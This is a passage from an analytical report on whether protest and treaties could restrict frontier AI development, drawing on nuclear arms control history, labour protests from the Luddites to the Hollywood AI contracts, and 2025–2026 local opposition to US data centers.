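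About 190 countries belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea left in 2003. Kennedy warned in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them in 2026. The treaty's inspections helped keep the number low by making it easier for governments to trust that their neighbours were not building a bomb. The number also stayed low because many governments had alliances or didn't want the bomb.

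In CFR's terms, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) resembles Regulated Bipolarity, with a few holders and shared rules. A respondent thinking of the NPT could reasonably have expected a binding AI treaty to concentrate capability, as 43 percent did. Protesters had little influence on the NPT's wording. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts in 1967 because both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

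That origin is also the treaty's weakness, since the countries without weapons have waited more than fifty years for the others to disarm. Members meet about every five years to review progress. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) reports that the May 2026 meeting deadlocked over Iran, after the previous two had failed over other regional disputes.

Frustration with the NPT helped campaigners win the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017, which, unlike the NPT, bans the weapons for everyone. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition of advocacy groups, worked with sympathetic governments, which held conferences on what a nuclear war would do to people. They then took the proposal to the UN General Assembly, where every country has one vote and none has a veto.

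The treaty came into force in 2021, and 101 countries have joined or are joining it, according to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026). The nine nuclear-armed states have stayed out, as have NATO members, Japan, South Korea and Australia, which rely on American weapons for protection. The treaty's first review conference ended on December 4, 2026, with a declaration rejecting nuclear deterrence, according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). Members also agreed to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it, Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports.

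Knopf says the ban's supporters knew that no nuclear-armed state would join and hoped to strengthen the norm against the weapons over time. That may yet happen, but so far the campaigners have won coherent rules only among countries that had no nuclear weapons to give up. However many other governments signed it, an AI treaty without the United States and China would likewise leave out the countries with the most advanced AI.

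### Arms limits in 2026

Most of the agreements that limited the largest arsenals have ended. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it. New START, which limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026) point out in *(Just Like) New START is Over* that this left the two countries without a bilateral limit on such weapons for the first time in decades. They also mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

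Six months later there was still no replacement. Russia had offered to keep the main limits temporarily, while the United States wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In late September the Kremlin complained that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

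On November 19 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed Reagan's 1982 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. Reagan adopted the statement under pressure from the Freeze, and it has outlasted the treaty he signed, perhaps because leaders can repeat it without giving anything up.

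### How far the comparison with AI holds

Governments owned the nuclear weapons, so a president who wanted to stop testing could order it. Private companies build frontier AI, so a government that wanted them to stop would need a law or strong regulatory powers, and the companies could lobby against it or go to court. But unlike weapons contractors, who could not have suspended the arms race, AI companies can slow down without waiting for a treaty, and several of their leaders said in 2026 that they might.

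Limits on AI are also harder to verify than limits on nuclear weapons. Aircraft could collect the debris of an atmospheric test thousands of kilometers away, and satellites could count missile silos. Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory and checked what left it. Satellites can also find a large data center, but they can't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors who could see that might also learn the company's secrets. Watching a company delete a model also proves less than watching a government destroy a missile, because the company may have kept a copy.

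One way around this is to ban what others can detect from a distance, as the 1963 treaty did. For AI, that might mean limiting the size of data centers. Nuclear testing moved underground after the treaty, and AI developers would likely find workarounds too. They could spread training over many smaller sites or get more out of the chips they were allowed. Even a mature inspection system can fail. According to Arete News, the International Atomic Energy Agency has lost continuity of knowledge over Iran's enriched uranium, and Iran says that war made inspections impossible.

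Restraint is more expensive for AI than it was for nuclear weapons because AI has commercial value. Nuclear weapons earned their owners nothing, and the New York marchers of 1982 could promise that a freeze would release money for "human needs". A halt to frontier AI would cost companies and their investors revenue, and users would have to wait for better products. A campaign for a halt would also lack a starting point like Hiroshima, which had shown everyone what nuclear weapons could do.

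Forsberg's insight about wording probably applies to AI too, since Americans who would reject a halt by their own country alone might accept one that also bound China. But the Freeze proposed to stop two arsenals that its supporters regarded as equal. China refuses to join talks with the United States and Russia on reducing nuclear weapons because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. It could object to an AI freeze on similar grounds, since it has far less computing power than the United States. China would probably need to be offered something in exchange for staying behind, such as access to the leading American models, much as the NPT offered reactors to countries that gave up nuclear weapons.

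## Protests by workers, from machine-breaking to AI contracts

Employers need workers' labor, which gives workers a form of pressure that campaigners against nuclear weapons lacked. Workers have long used it against new machines, and job displacement is one of the grievances in CFR's survey question. Workers have changed how employers use a technology more often than they have stopped its development.

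### The Luddites

Between 1811 and 1816, textile workers in the English Midlands and north smashed machines in the name of Ned Ludd, a probably mythical apprentice. "Luddite" now means someone who dislikes technology, but the original Luddites had narrower aims, which differed by region. *'Engines of Mischief'* (Randall, 2006) describes three campaigns in 1811 and 1812.

Stocking-makers in Nottinghamshire worked on knitting frames themselves. They objected to falling pay and to employers using wide frames to make cheap stockings, cut from flat cloth and sewn up, but not to machines as such. In one house, attackers smashed all the wide frames and left the standard ones alone. In Yorkshire, croppers, the skilled workers who finished woollen cloth by hand, fought shearing frames that threatened to end their trade. Weavers in Lancashire and Cheshire attacked steam-powered looms while people were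 also rioting over food prices.

Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, called attacks like those in Nottinghamshire "collective bargaining by riot". Unions were illegal, and the stocking-makers lived in scattered villages where an ordinary strike was hard to organise. Breaking the knitting frames stopped production and kept other workers from taking the job for less. The attacks sometimes worked, as in November 1811, when some employers agreed to pay sixpence more for each pair of black silk stockings. But others ignored such agreements, and the attacks resumed.

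In March 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. Hobsbawm puts the number of troops sent against the Luddites at 12,000, more than Wellington took to fight the French in Spain and Portugal in 1808. Randall cites an estimate of perhaps 35,000, which includes local militia. Mass hangings in January 1813 ended the main campaign, though smaller outbreaks continued until 1816.

Small employers were more likely than large ones to lose their machines. By early April 1812, most of the small Yorkshire workshops that had bought shearing frames to keep up with larger rivals had either taken them down or seen them smashed. These workshops then had to compete by hand against large mills, which could defend their machines and kept them. At Rawfolds, for example, soldiers whom the mill owner William Cartwright had stationed behind stone barricades drove off the attackers, two of whom died.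 The Luddites therefore probably gave the biggest firms an advantage, as higher fixed costs do in the entry model.

The Lancashire weavers burned down a mill that housed about 170 steam looms, and another firm stopped using its own, but the weavers won no general concessions. In 1816 Luddites wrecked the lace machines at John Heathcoat's factory in Loughborough, in the Midlands. Heathcoat moved the business to Devon, in the southwest, where it prospered.

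Hobsbawm argued that machine-breaking could delay mechanization. Cloth workers in Wiltshire rioted in 1802, and according to an 1816 petition, the machines they opposed had been absent from Trowbridge during the war with France but were now spreading. Hobsbawm was writing in defense of the early labor movement, and his essay offers only a few such examples. Most resistance came too late, he explained, because employers tended to introduce machines during booms, when people could find other work. By the time a slump came, new operators were running the machines, so the old workers could no longer resist by withholding their labor.

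### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

The largest wave of unrest in English history began in August 1830, when farm workers started burning barns and breaking threshing machines, which separate grain from its husks. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of their winter income, and a horse-powered machine let one worker do the work of five. By 1832 there had been more than 3,000 incidents. They became known as the Swing riots, after "Captain Swing", the name signed on threatening letters to farmers.

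*Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) tested whether threshing machines caused the riots. It used newspaper advertisements and farming surveys to identify which of 9,674 parishes had them. Riots broke out in 13.6 percent of the parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1 percent of those with at least one.

That comparison could mislead, for instance because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil as a natural experiment. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. If clay affected riots only by reducing the number of machines, the calculation works like the one for rain and the Tea Party rallies. A parish entirely on clay had 0.034 fewer recorded machines than a parish with no clay, and 0.218 fewer riots:

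extra riots per machine = 0.218 / 0.034 ≈ 6.4

Parishes with more clay were not noticeably calmer before 1830, which supports the assumption. But the machines can't have caused 6.4 riots each. At that rate, the roughly 600 machines in the data would have caused about 3,800 riots, and the data include just under 3,000.

The likely explanation is that the records miss most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those had an advertisement mentioning one. If the records are equally incomplete everywhere, each actual machine added about 0.7 riots (6.4 × 36/320), which is still large compared with the average of 0.3 riots per parish.

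In the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the other half, probably because displaced workers could move to the towns for other jobs. Caprettini and Voth conclude in a post for the LSE that modern societies may want to provide welfare and alternative employment instead of slowing the adoption of technology.

The rioters did slow the spread of the machines, however. They attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone, and Hobsbawm says the machines never returned on anything like the old scale, although the workers soon lost the wage increases they had won. A 2017 working paper version of the study, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, reports that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas with riots. The 2020 article doesn't include this finding among its main results,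 so the finding deserves less weight.

Farm workers had little bargaining power, and the courts sentenced 252 people to death. The workers still succeeded, partly because many employers didn't much want the machines. Some farmers left them outside for the rioters to break, and magistrates in many places advised farmers to stop using them. Farmers also paid local taxes to support people who were out of work in winter, which reduced the savings from a machine. Hobsbawm thought it impossible to say how much of the delay was due to the rioters and how much to reluctant employers. Protests against AI at work would similarly have the best chance where employers gain little from using it.

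### From riots to electoral reform

The Swing riots may also have changed Parliament. The Whigs, who had taken office in November 1830, wanted to give more property owners the vote and the growing industrial cities seats in Parliament. The House of Commons approved their bill by a single vote in March 1831. The Whigs then called an election and won it easily, and the Great Reform Act became law in 1832. It roughly doubled the electorate, from 2–3 percent of the English population to 4–6 percent.

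*Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) compared 244 English constituencies by the number of riots within 10 kilometers. With controls for earlier election results and local conditions, each extra riot raised the share of seats won by reformers in 1831 by 0.47 percentage points. The riots did not predict the results of the 1830 election, which mostly took place before the unrest spread, so the affected areas probably did not already favor reform. Aidt and Franck argue that voters who saw the violence supported limited reform because they feared a revolution.

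The average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, so the estimate implies a gain of about 4.5 points. Reformers' share of seats rose 13.7 points between the two elections, from 42.9 to 56.6 percent. The riots would therefore explain about a third of the rise, although Aidt and Franck say about half. Their other methods gave effects two to five times as large. One used each constituency's travel time from the village in Kent where the riots began, because the unrest spread along the roads.

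Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, disputes these larger figures, attributing them to a method that ignored that the effect of riots varied between places and was not linear in their number. If Saiegh is right, the evidence doesn't show that the riots were instrumental in passing the reform, or that fear of revolution drove the vote. The riots may have won the Whigs some seats, but the claim that they decided the election looks too strong.

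The rioters had not organised to demand electoral reform, and farm workers did not get the vote in 1832. If the riots did help to pass the act, they mainly benefited people with property. Unrest over jobs lost to AI could likewise change who governs without giving displaced workers what they want or affecting who builds frontier models.

### Hollywood's AI terms

In 2023 American film and television writers went on strike for 148 days, and actors for 118. The issues included AI and pay from streaming. Both unions won limits on how studios use AI.

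The writers' contract prevents studios from using AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or pay. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio can't require them to. The studio must also tell writers if any material it gives them is AI-generated. The actors' contract requires studios to get an actor's consent, and usually to pay, before using a digital replica of that actor. The rules were weaker for synthetic performers, computer-generated characters that don't reproduce a particular actor. A studio that wanted to use one in place of a human had to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain.

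These terms restrict how one industry uses AI in its workplaces but do not limit AI development. The companies building frontier language models did not sign the contracts. The writers' union also failed to settle whether studios could train AI on its members' scripts, and only reserved the right to object.

Video game performers began a strike over AI in July 2024 that lasted almost eleven months. Their new contract requires consent and disclosure for digital replicas, and it lets performers suspend that consent during a strike. Without that right, a company could keep generating new lines in a striking actor's voice.

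The writers' 2026 contract keeps the 2023 protections and adds one about training. Broadcast's *More than 90% of writers' guild vote in favour of new contract* reports that studios must notify the union in writing if they license scripts to train generative AI, and that the union can ask to discuss payment. This comes closer to affecting AI development than anything in the 2023 contract, but it doesn't give writers a veto or bind AI companies that train on scripts without a license. If writers eventually win payments, training data will cost more, which would slightly favor the richest developers.

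Actors also approved a new contract in June 2026, which union leaders say protects members against synthetic actors (Dalton, 2026, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*). In October they approved contracts for television animation (Ray, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*).

Members were less engaged than in 2023. Screen Daily reports that 4,738 writers voted on the 2026 contract, compared with about 9,000 three years earlier, and Dalton puts turnout among actors at about 19 percent. Low turnout might only mean members were content, since more than 90 percent of voters in each union approved the deal.

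Both contracts last four years instead of the usual three. SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) says the studios proposed the extra year for stability, and the actors' union agreed once the studios had made it worthwhile. The writers' terms run until May 2030. If AI becomes much better at writing or acting before then, the unions will have little opportunity to strike for stronger protections.

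The unions had considerable leverage in 2023 because they represented most of the writers and actors on major American productions, and AI could not yet replace either group. Freelance illustrators and translators, who also feared losing work to AI, had no comparable union to bargain for them.

### Google and Project Maven

Some workers have protested against what their employer's AI does to other people. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage. When Google's employees learned in 2018 that the company was involved, about 4,000 signed a letter asking it to withdraw, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019. It also published AI principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms.

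The employees had strong leverage because other companies were eager to hire AI specialists. Google also had little immediate revenue to lose by giving in. The contract was initially worth about $9 million, although internal emails suggested the work could eventually bring in $250 million a year.

The Pentagon continued Project Maven with other companies. Palantir, which makes data-analysis software, became the main contractor, and Microsoft, Amazon and the weapons company Anduril also worked on it. In 2024 the US Army gave Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for Maven software, and in 2025 the Pentagon raised the limit to about $1.3 billion. NATO also bought a version.

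The protest therefore changed which company did the work more than whether anyone did it. Its effect on the project depends on how much later Palantir and the others started than Google would have, and how much worse their work was. Nobody has published a good estimate of either. Google's withdrawal also gave Palantir an opening in military AI, so the protest may have slightly increased the number of capable suppliers.

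In February 2025 Google dropped its commitment not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, less than seven years after making it. Its executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. That July the Pentagon awarded Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

Google had also become less tolerant of protest. In April 2024 it fired about 50 employees after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract for Google and Amazon to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. The contract was much larger than Google's share of Maven, and the company had cut 12,000 jobs the year before, so employees had less reason to expect concessions.

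The Pentagon also quickly found a substitute frontier developer after its dispute with Anthropic in early 2026. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their own companies to hold to Anthropic's limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Doing so would have left the Pentagon with fewer alternatives. Within hours of the government's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Sam Altman said the agreement respected the same two limits, but critics doubted that its wording would enforce them.

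### Staff at frontier companies

Employees of frontier AI companies have more influence over who builds frontier AI than other workers do, because they have the skills to build it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. He was back within five days, and most of the board left. The employees had a financial interest in the outcome, since the crisis threatened a planned sale of their shares, and they wanted to keep the company going. Employees who wanted to slow it down would probably find it harder to get nearly all their colleagues to join them.

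Discontented employees can also leave and start a competitor. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020, partly because they disagreed with its direction on safety. Their departure eventually added a company to the frontier, an unusual case of dissent within a company making frontier capability less concentrated. This would be harder to repeat now because a new frontier developer needs far more computing power than Anthropic did when it started. Someone who resigns over safety in 2026, as Jacob Coxon did in September, is more likely to influence public debate than to change the number of developers.

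A strike at one frontier company would have the same weakness as the protest against Maven, since rivals could continue the work and take its customers. To slow frontier development, employees would have to act at all the leading companies at once. Employees at each company might hesitate, as the companies themselves do, because they would worry that the others would keep working.

### Whether AI weakens strikes

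A strike puts pressure on an employer by stopping production. If AI can do part of the strikers' work, the employer loses less:

daily cost of a strike = cost with no replacement × (1 − share of output AI can replace)

Suppose a strike would cost a studio $10 million a day if nobody could replace the strikers. If AI can keep 60 percent of production going, the cost falls to $4 million a day. The studio can then hold out longer, while the strikers still lose all their wages.

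This assumes that the studio can sell what AI produces without the strikers, which is sometimes false. If AI does 90 percent of the tasks in making a product but the last 10 percent still requires people, those people can stop all the output by leaving. Their leverage could even grow, because paying a few essential workers more is cheap compared with losing all the output. Hobsbawm gives a similar explanation for why the cloth finishers, including the Yorkshire croppers, resisted for so long. They were highly skilled and kept much of their control over the labor market even after partial mechanisation. But this protects only the workers who remain essential, and only until machines can do their work too.

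Workers are therefore likely to get better terms if they bargain before AI can do their jobs, as Hollywood's writers did in 2023. Workers whom AI has already replaced can't strike, but they can still vote and demonstrate. As AI displaces more people, they may press governments rather than employers about jobs, and governments can restrict the development of AI as well as its use.

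## Local opposition to data centers in the United States

Residents near planned data centers have pressed governments to stop AI projects, mostly through petitions, crowded hearings, lawsuits and local votes. They did so without waiting to see whether they would lose their jobs to AI, and they have often won. Frontier developers can't train models without data centers, so these campaigns are the closest there is to a direct test of whether protest can restrict an input to frontier AI.

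### The growth of the opposition

Most of the figures in circulation come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs. Its *Q2 2025 UPDATE* reports that local opposition blocked or delayed 20 projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025, more than in all earlier quarters since 2023 combined. The *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* puts the total for 2025 at $156 billion, though it also gives a figure of $152 billion. In the first quarter of 2026, opposition affected at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion, which Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* calls the largest quarterly figure on record. The total fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

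The table also includes a count of the projects in 2025 from Northeastern University's *Economist Snapshot*. The averages are rough because some developers never disclosed a value.

| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Announced value | Average per project | Opposition groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 20 | $98 billion | $4.9 billion | 188 |
| All of 2025 | At least 48 | $156 billion | $3.3 billion | 396 |
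| January–March 2026 | At least 75 | $130 billion | $1.7 billion | 833 |
| April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | $1.5 billion | 843 |

Nearly two-thirds of the 2025 value came from a single quarter, so a few very large projects can make up most of the total. The average contested project has since become much smaller. The number of groups almost stopped growing in spring 2026, perhaps because campaigners had already organised in every state except Hawaii.

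*Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that $64 billion of planned investment stopped in the third quarter of 2026. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the climate company Relae counted 16 projects stopped by opposition, up from seven a year earlier. Data Center Watch counts far more projects than Relae does, so the drop from its 45 to Relae's 16 doesn't mean that the opposition weakened.

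Most Americans oppose data centers near their homes. Rogelberg (2026), in *Data center hate is snowballing*, cites a June poll by Heatmap Pro that put the share at seven in ten. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* reports a lower figure of 59%. Opposition is strongest among Democrats and young people, but it has grown in every group. In South Carolina, Republicans have led a bill to restrict tax incentives for data centers. Miquel Vila, the lead researcher at Data Center Watch, told Rogelberg that Democrats tend to object to the environmental effects and Republicans to secrecy, falling property values and higher utility bills. Some backers of data centers say China funds the opposition, but experts told Rogelberg there is little evidence for this.

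### What the totals count

*Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez, 2026), from Relae, then called Carbon Direct, best explains how such a count works. It describes 46 projects in 20 states between January 2024 and May 2026. Researchers searched tracking websites, local news and government records. They included a project only if opposition had led directly to a refusal, a political reversal or a stall, and excluded projects that failed for other reasons, such as the lack of a grid connection.

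In 20 of the 46 cases, the developer withdrew before officials voted. Another 14 projects had stalled, officials had formally refused seven, three developers had returned with revised plans, and three local governments had banned data centers through zoning. (These figures total 47, so at least one project probably appears twice.) The report's summary says that opposition led to the cancellation of more than $170 billion of investment, but that figure is near the top of a range of $137 billion to $172 billion and includes the stalled projects, which may still go ahead.

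Data Center Watch's quarterly headlines combine blocked and delayed projects, which need separate totals because they have different effects. A developer who loses a site must find another or give up, while a delayed data center eventually supplies its compute. *The $64 Billion Backlash* (Crosley, 2026) divides an earlier total of $64 billion into $18 billion blocked and $46 billion delayed. If the same split applied to the $130 billion total for the first quarter of 2026, about $37 billion of projects would have been blocked. The totals also don't show how long each delay lasted, and a project that was blocked or delayed more than once could appear in two quarters.

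Announced value is a poor measure of lost compute as well. Gutierrez lists an Amazon data center in Warrenton, Virginia, at $39 million because Amazon disclosed only the land price. The same list puts an Arizona project with no named user at $14 billion. Many announcements are also speculative. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator was assessing requests to connect more than 410 gigawatts of new demand, mostly from data centers, although demand in Texas has never exceeded about 85 gigawatts.

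Electrical capacity is a better guide. Only 15 of Gutierrez's 46 projects disclosed it, for a total of about 8.2 gigawatts. If the other 31 were as large on average, the total would be about 25 gigawatts. That is less than 3 percent of the more than 1,000 gigawatts of grid connections that large users have requested in the United States. But it is about twice the capacity of the data centers due to open there in 2026, which one estimate put at 12 gigawatts. The amount of compute that the opposition has prevented therefore depends on how many of the projects would otherwise have opened.

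### A contested project in New Mexico

Project Jupiter, a campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, is part of Stargate, the data center program of OpenAI and Oracle, so it is unusually clear which frontier developer would use it. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) reconstruct the project's troubles from official filings. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts of data center construction.

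The developers planned to start operating in late 2026, using electricity from two on-site gas-fired power systems. In November 2025 they applied for air permits for both. In each application, they promised to keep nitrogen oxide emissions just under 250 tons a year, the threshold for much stricter rules. State regulators calculated that one system could emit up to 521 tons a year and the other up to 388.

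In March 2026 the State Land Office refused to let the project's gas pipeline cross state land. Three days later the environmental regulator postponed its decision from April to July and ordered a public hearing, citing about 7,155 public comments and the applicant's plan to change its application. In April Oracle dropped the turbines and applied to use fuel cells, which would emit only about 37 tons.

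The fuel cells still needed gas. Staff at the federal energy regulator objected that the pipeline lacked approval from the state's historic preservation office, and environmental groups intervened in the case. In May the regulator opened a full review. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect the campus to get its first power in 2029, although Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver in the first half of 2027.

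Knuhtsen and colleagues say that organised local opposition slowed every step. But the developers had chosen a design that barely met the pollution limits and needed a new pipeline, so some delay was likely even without protests. Nobody can say how much of the delay the protesters caused. If the campus opens about two years after Oracle's date, frontier training compute, growing at its recent rate, will have increased 25-fold in the meantime. OpenAI would need to find the capacity elsewhere, and it has other Stargate sites.

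Opponents have won more complete victories elsewhere. In Warrenton, the town council approved Amazon's project four to three in February 2023. Voters removed all four members who voted for it, the new council reversed the decision, and a court ruled the permit illegal. In Indianapolis, Google hid its involvement behind a shell company for almost six months. After a local reporter revealed this, opponents objected to the secrecy too. Google withdrew minutes before the deciding vote in September 2025, which allowed it to reapply after three months instead of a year.

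### Maine and New York

Opponents also took the issue to state legislatures. Legislators filed more than 300 bills about data centers in the first six weeks of 2026, according to Data Center Watch, and proposed statewide moratoria in 14 states.

Maine nearly became the first state to adopt a moratorium on data centers. The governor vetoed the bill in April, and Data Center Watch says the state came within one House vote of a ban. The moratorium would have mattered mainly as a precedent. Knuhtsen and colleagues point out that developers had planned less than five megawatts of data centers in Maine. One abandoned project in Wake County, North Carolina, would have used 250 megawatts.

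New York's moratorium had more to stop, with 30 applications pending. In May Governor Kathy Hochul ruled out a "flat-out moratorium" and said she didn't want the state to be "inhospitable" to a growing industry. By mid-June the legislature had passed a one-year pause on permits for large data centers. In July Hochul issued an executive order for a year-long moratorium while the state wrote rules, then put it at the center of her reelection campaign (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause*). She said the scale of the proposed projects had helped persuade her. Protest probably helped too, since it is hard to see why legislators would have acted or Hochul would have campaigned on the issue if voters had been indifferent.

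Some New York lawmakers want the state to go further than its data center moratorium. On December 2, a bill with strict rules for data centers was on its way to Governor Hochul, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026).

Other states hesitated to follow New York, but cities and counties acted faster. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August most states had at least one local government that had moved to pause construction. Demonstrations continued, including one in Imperial, California, on July 18, but these came after Hochul's order and so can't have caused it. The November votes are better evidence of how much support the opponents had.

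### The November votes

On November 3, 2026, voters chose the more restrictive side in 40 of 41 local contests about data centers. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, breaks down the results:

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Full bans approved | 5 |
| Partial bans approved, mostly on large data centers | 12 |
| Six-month moratoria approved | 3 |
| Other binding restrictions approved | 5 |
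| Binding measures in favor of data centers rejected | 6 |
| Nonbinding votes against data centers | 9 |

The six local votes held earlier in the year went against data centers. So did the later ones, except in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects.

Data center questions mostly reach the ballot where a project has already caused a dispute, so the 40 victories aren't a random sample of American opinion. More than half of the contests were in Ohio, but the result is probably close to what other Ohioans think. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers in an October poll by Bowling Green State University. Ohio already has more than 200 data centers, so unlike Maine it is a place where developers want to build.

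Texas matters even more, with a quarter of the country's planned AI construction. Its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, campaigned heavily on data centers and promised an "immediate moratorium" until the legislature passes protections for residents (Bickerton, 2026, *Texas hits brakes on data centers*, citing campaign statements). She also benefited from a national swing to Democrats, who gained a net 262 state legislative seats, so her win doesn't show that the promise decided the election. The incumbent, Greg Abbott, had already ordered a pause on grid connections and an audit of projects, which reduced the difference between the candidates' positions. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) found limited evidence that the issue consistently decides elections.

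Of the 34 governors whose races had clear results by November 4, 35 percent supported data center bans or moratoria and another 59 percent supported regulation, according to Data Center Watch's *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026). Half of the Democrats backed a ban or moratorium, compared with 8 percent of the Republicans.

### The case against bans

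Data centers bring investment and pay property tax, and building them employs a lot of people. S&P Global's *Data center opposition gains momentum as power demand spikes* (2026) says many projects have gone ahead with the promise of jobs and tax revenue. Some companies also pay for public infrastructure. Microsoft spent $31 million on a water recycling plant in Quincy, Washington, which it leases to the city for $10 a year. President Trump has argued more bluntly that communities which oppose data centers "want to end up being backwards and poor", according to *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026).

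A local ban may also fail to prevent some of the harms. Neighbouring towns often share a grid, so a data center in the next county can raise electricity prices in a town that refused it, without giving that town any tax revenue. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in nearby Hermantown, Minnesota, but Superior has no control over that project.

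Opponents reply that the benefits are smaller than developers claim. A finished data center employs few people for its size, and many local governments give up part of the tax revenue to attract one. Rogelberg cites projections that data centers will raise wholesale electricity costs by 6 to 29 percent by the end of the decade. In Pittsylvania County, Virginia, opponents publicised a Harvard estimate that a proposed data center's gas plant would cause $625 million in healthcare costs. The county's supervisors rejected the project by six votes to one.

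Communities can address some of these objections by setting conditions on data centers without banning them. Voters in Perry, Ohio, for instance, required developers seeking certain tax breaks to give the community financial guarantees.

Bans could also shift projects to poorer places. Only two of Gutierrez's 46 projects were in areas with a high concentration of low-income residents by the federal threshold, and only four were in areas with a high concentration of people of color. Gutierrez infers that such communities are less able to stop a project. That may be right, but the study doesn't compare these projects with those that went ahead, so it can't show how often poorer communities tried and failed.

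### Whether the opposition reduced compute

Forecasters disagree about how many data centers will open late. In February 2026, the data firm Sightline Climate estimated that as many as half of those due worldwide that year could face delays, and that up to 11 gigawatts of capacity showed no sign of construction (Axios, *Global AI data center boom hits delays*, 2026). According to Patrizio's *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (2026), a July report by the energy intelligence firm Currence gave similar figures. The 11-gigawatt figure appears in both reports, so they may not be independent.

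Knuhtsen and colleagues think such estimates are badly wrong for the United States. Using satellite images, they found that the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than the 5 gigawatts that Sightline had counted for the whole country. They argue that most of the missing projects never had the financing, equipment or grid connection to open in 2026. In the six months to June 2026, their own forecast for the end of the year changed by only about 1 percent for data centers that the largest cloud companies build for themselves, and by less than 5 percent for those that other firms build to rent out.

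Suppose capacity doubles every year. A shortfall then corresponds to a delay of:

delay = 12 months × log₂(1 / (1 − shortfall))

A 1 percent shortfall is a delay of about five days, and a 5 percent shortfall is about four weeks. Even if the full four weeks fell on the leading American developers, the delay would be less than a third of their 93-day lead over the best open-weight model in December. Opposition accounts for only part of the shortfall, because the forecast covers delays from all causes.

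SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in discrediting rival forecasts, and Data Center Watch and Relae, which sell reports and advice on these conflicts, have one in emphasising the opposition. But Industrial Info Resources' later report, *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* (October), agrees with SemiAnalysis that construction has continued. It described cancellations and moratoria as real but "not the whole story".

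The true effect could be larger than 1 to 5 percent for two reasons. First, a change in a forecast measures only what surprised the forecasters, and SemiAnalysis had already left out most of the speculative projects that opponents later stopped. Second, it can take more than four years to get from buying land to opening a data center, so most data centers opening in 2026 had their sites before the opposition became strong. Projects that residents blocked in 2025 and 2026 would mostly have opened in 2028 or later.

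Developers can replace many blocked projects because they propose far more sites than they need. Capacity will fall only if opponents block projects faster than developers can replace them. A long moratorium in Texas would come much closer to doing that than dozens of bans in places where nobody planned to build.

### Shortages of power and equipment

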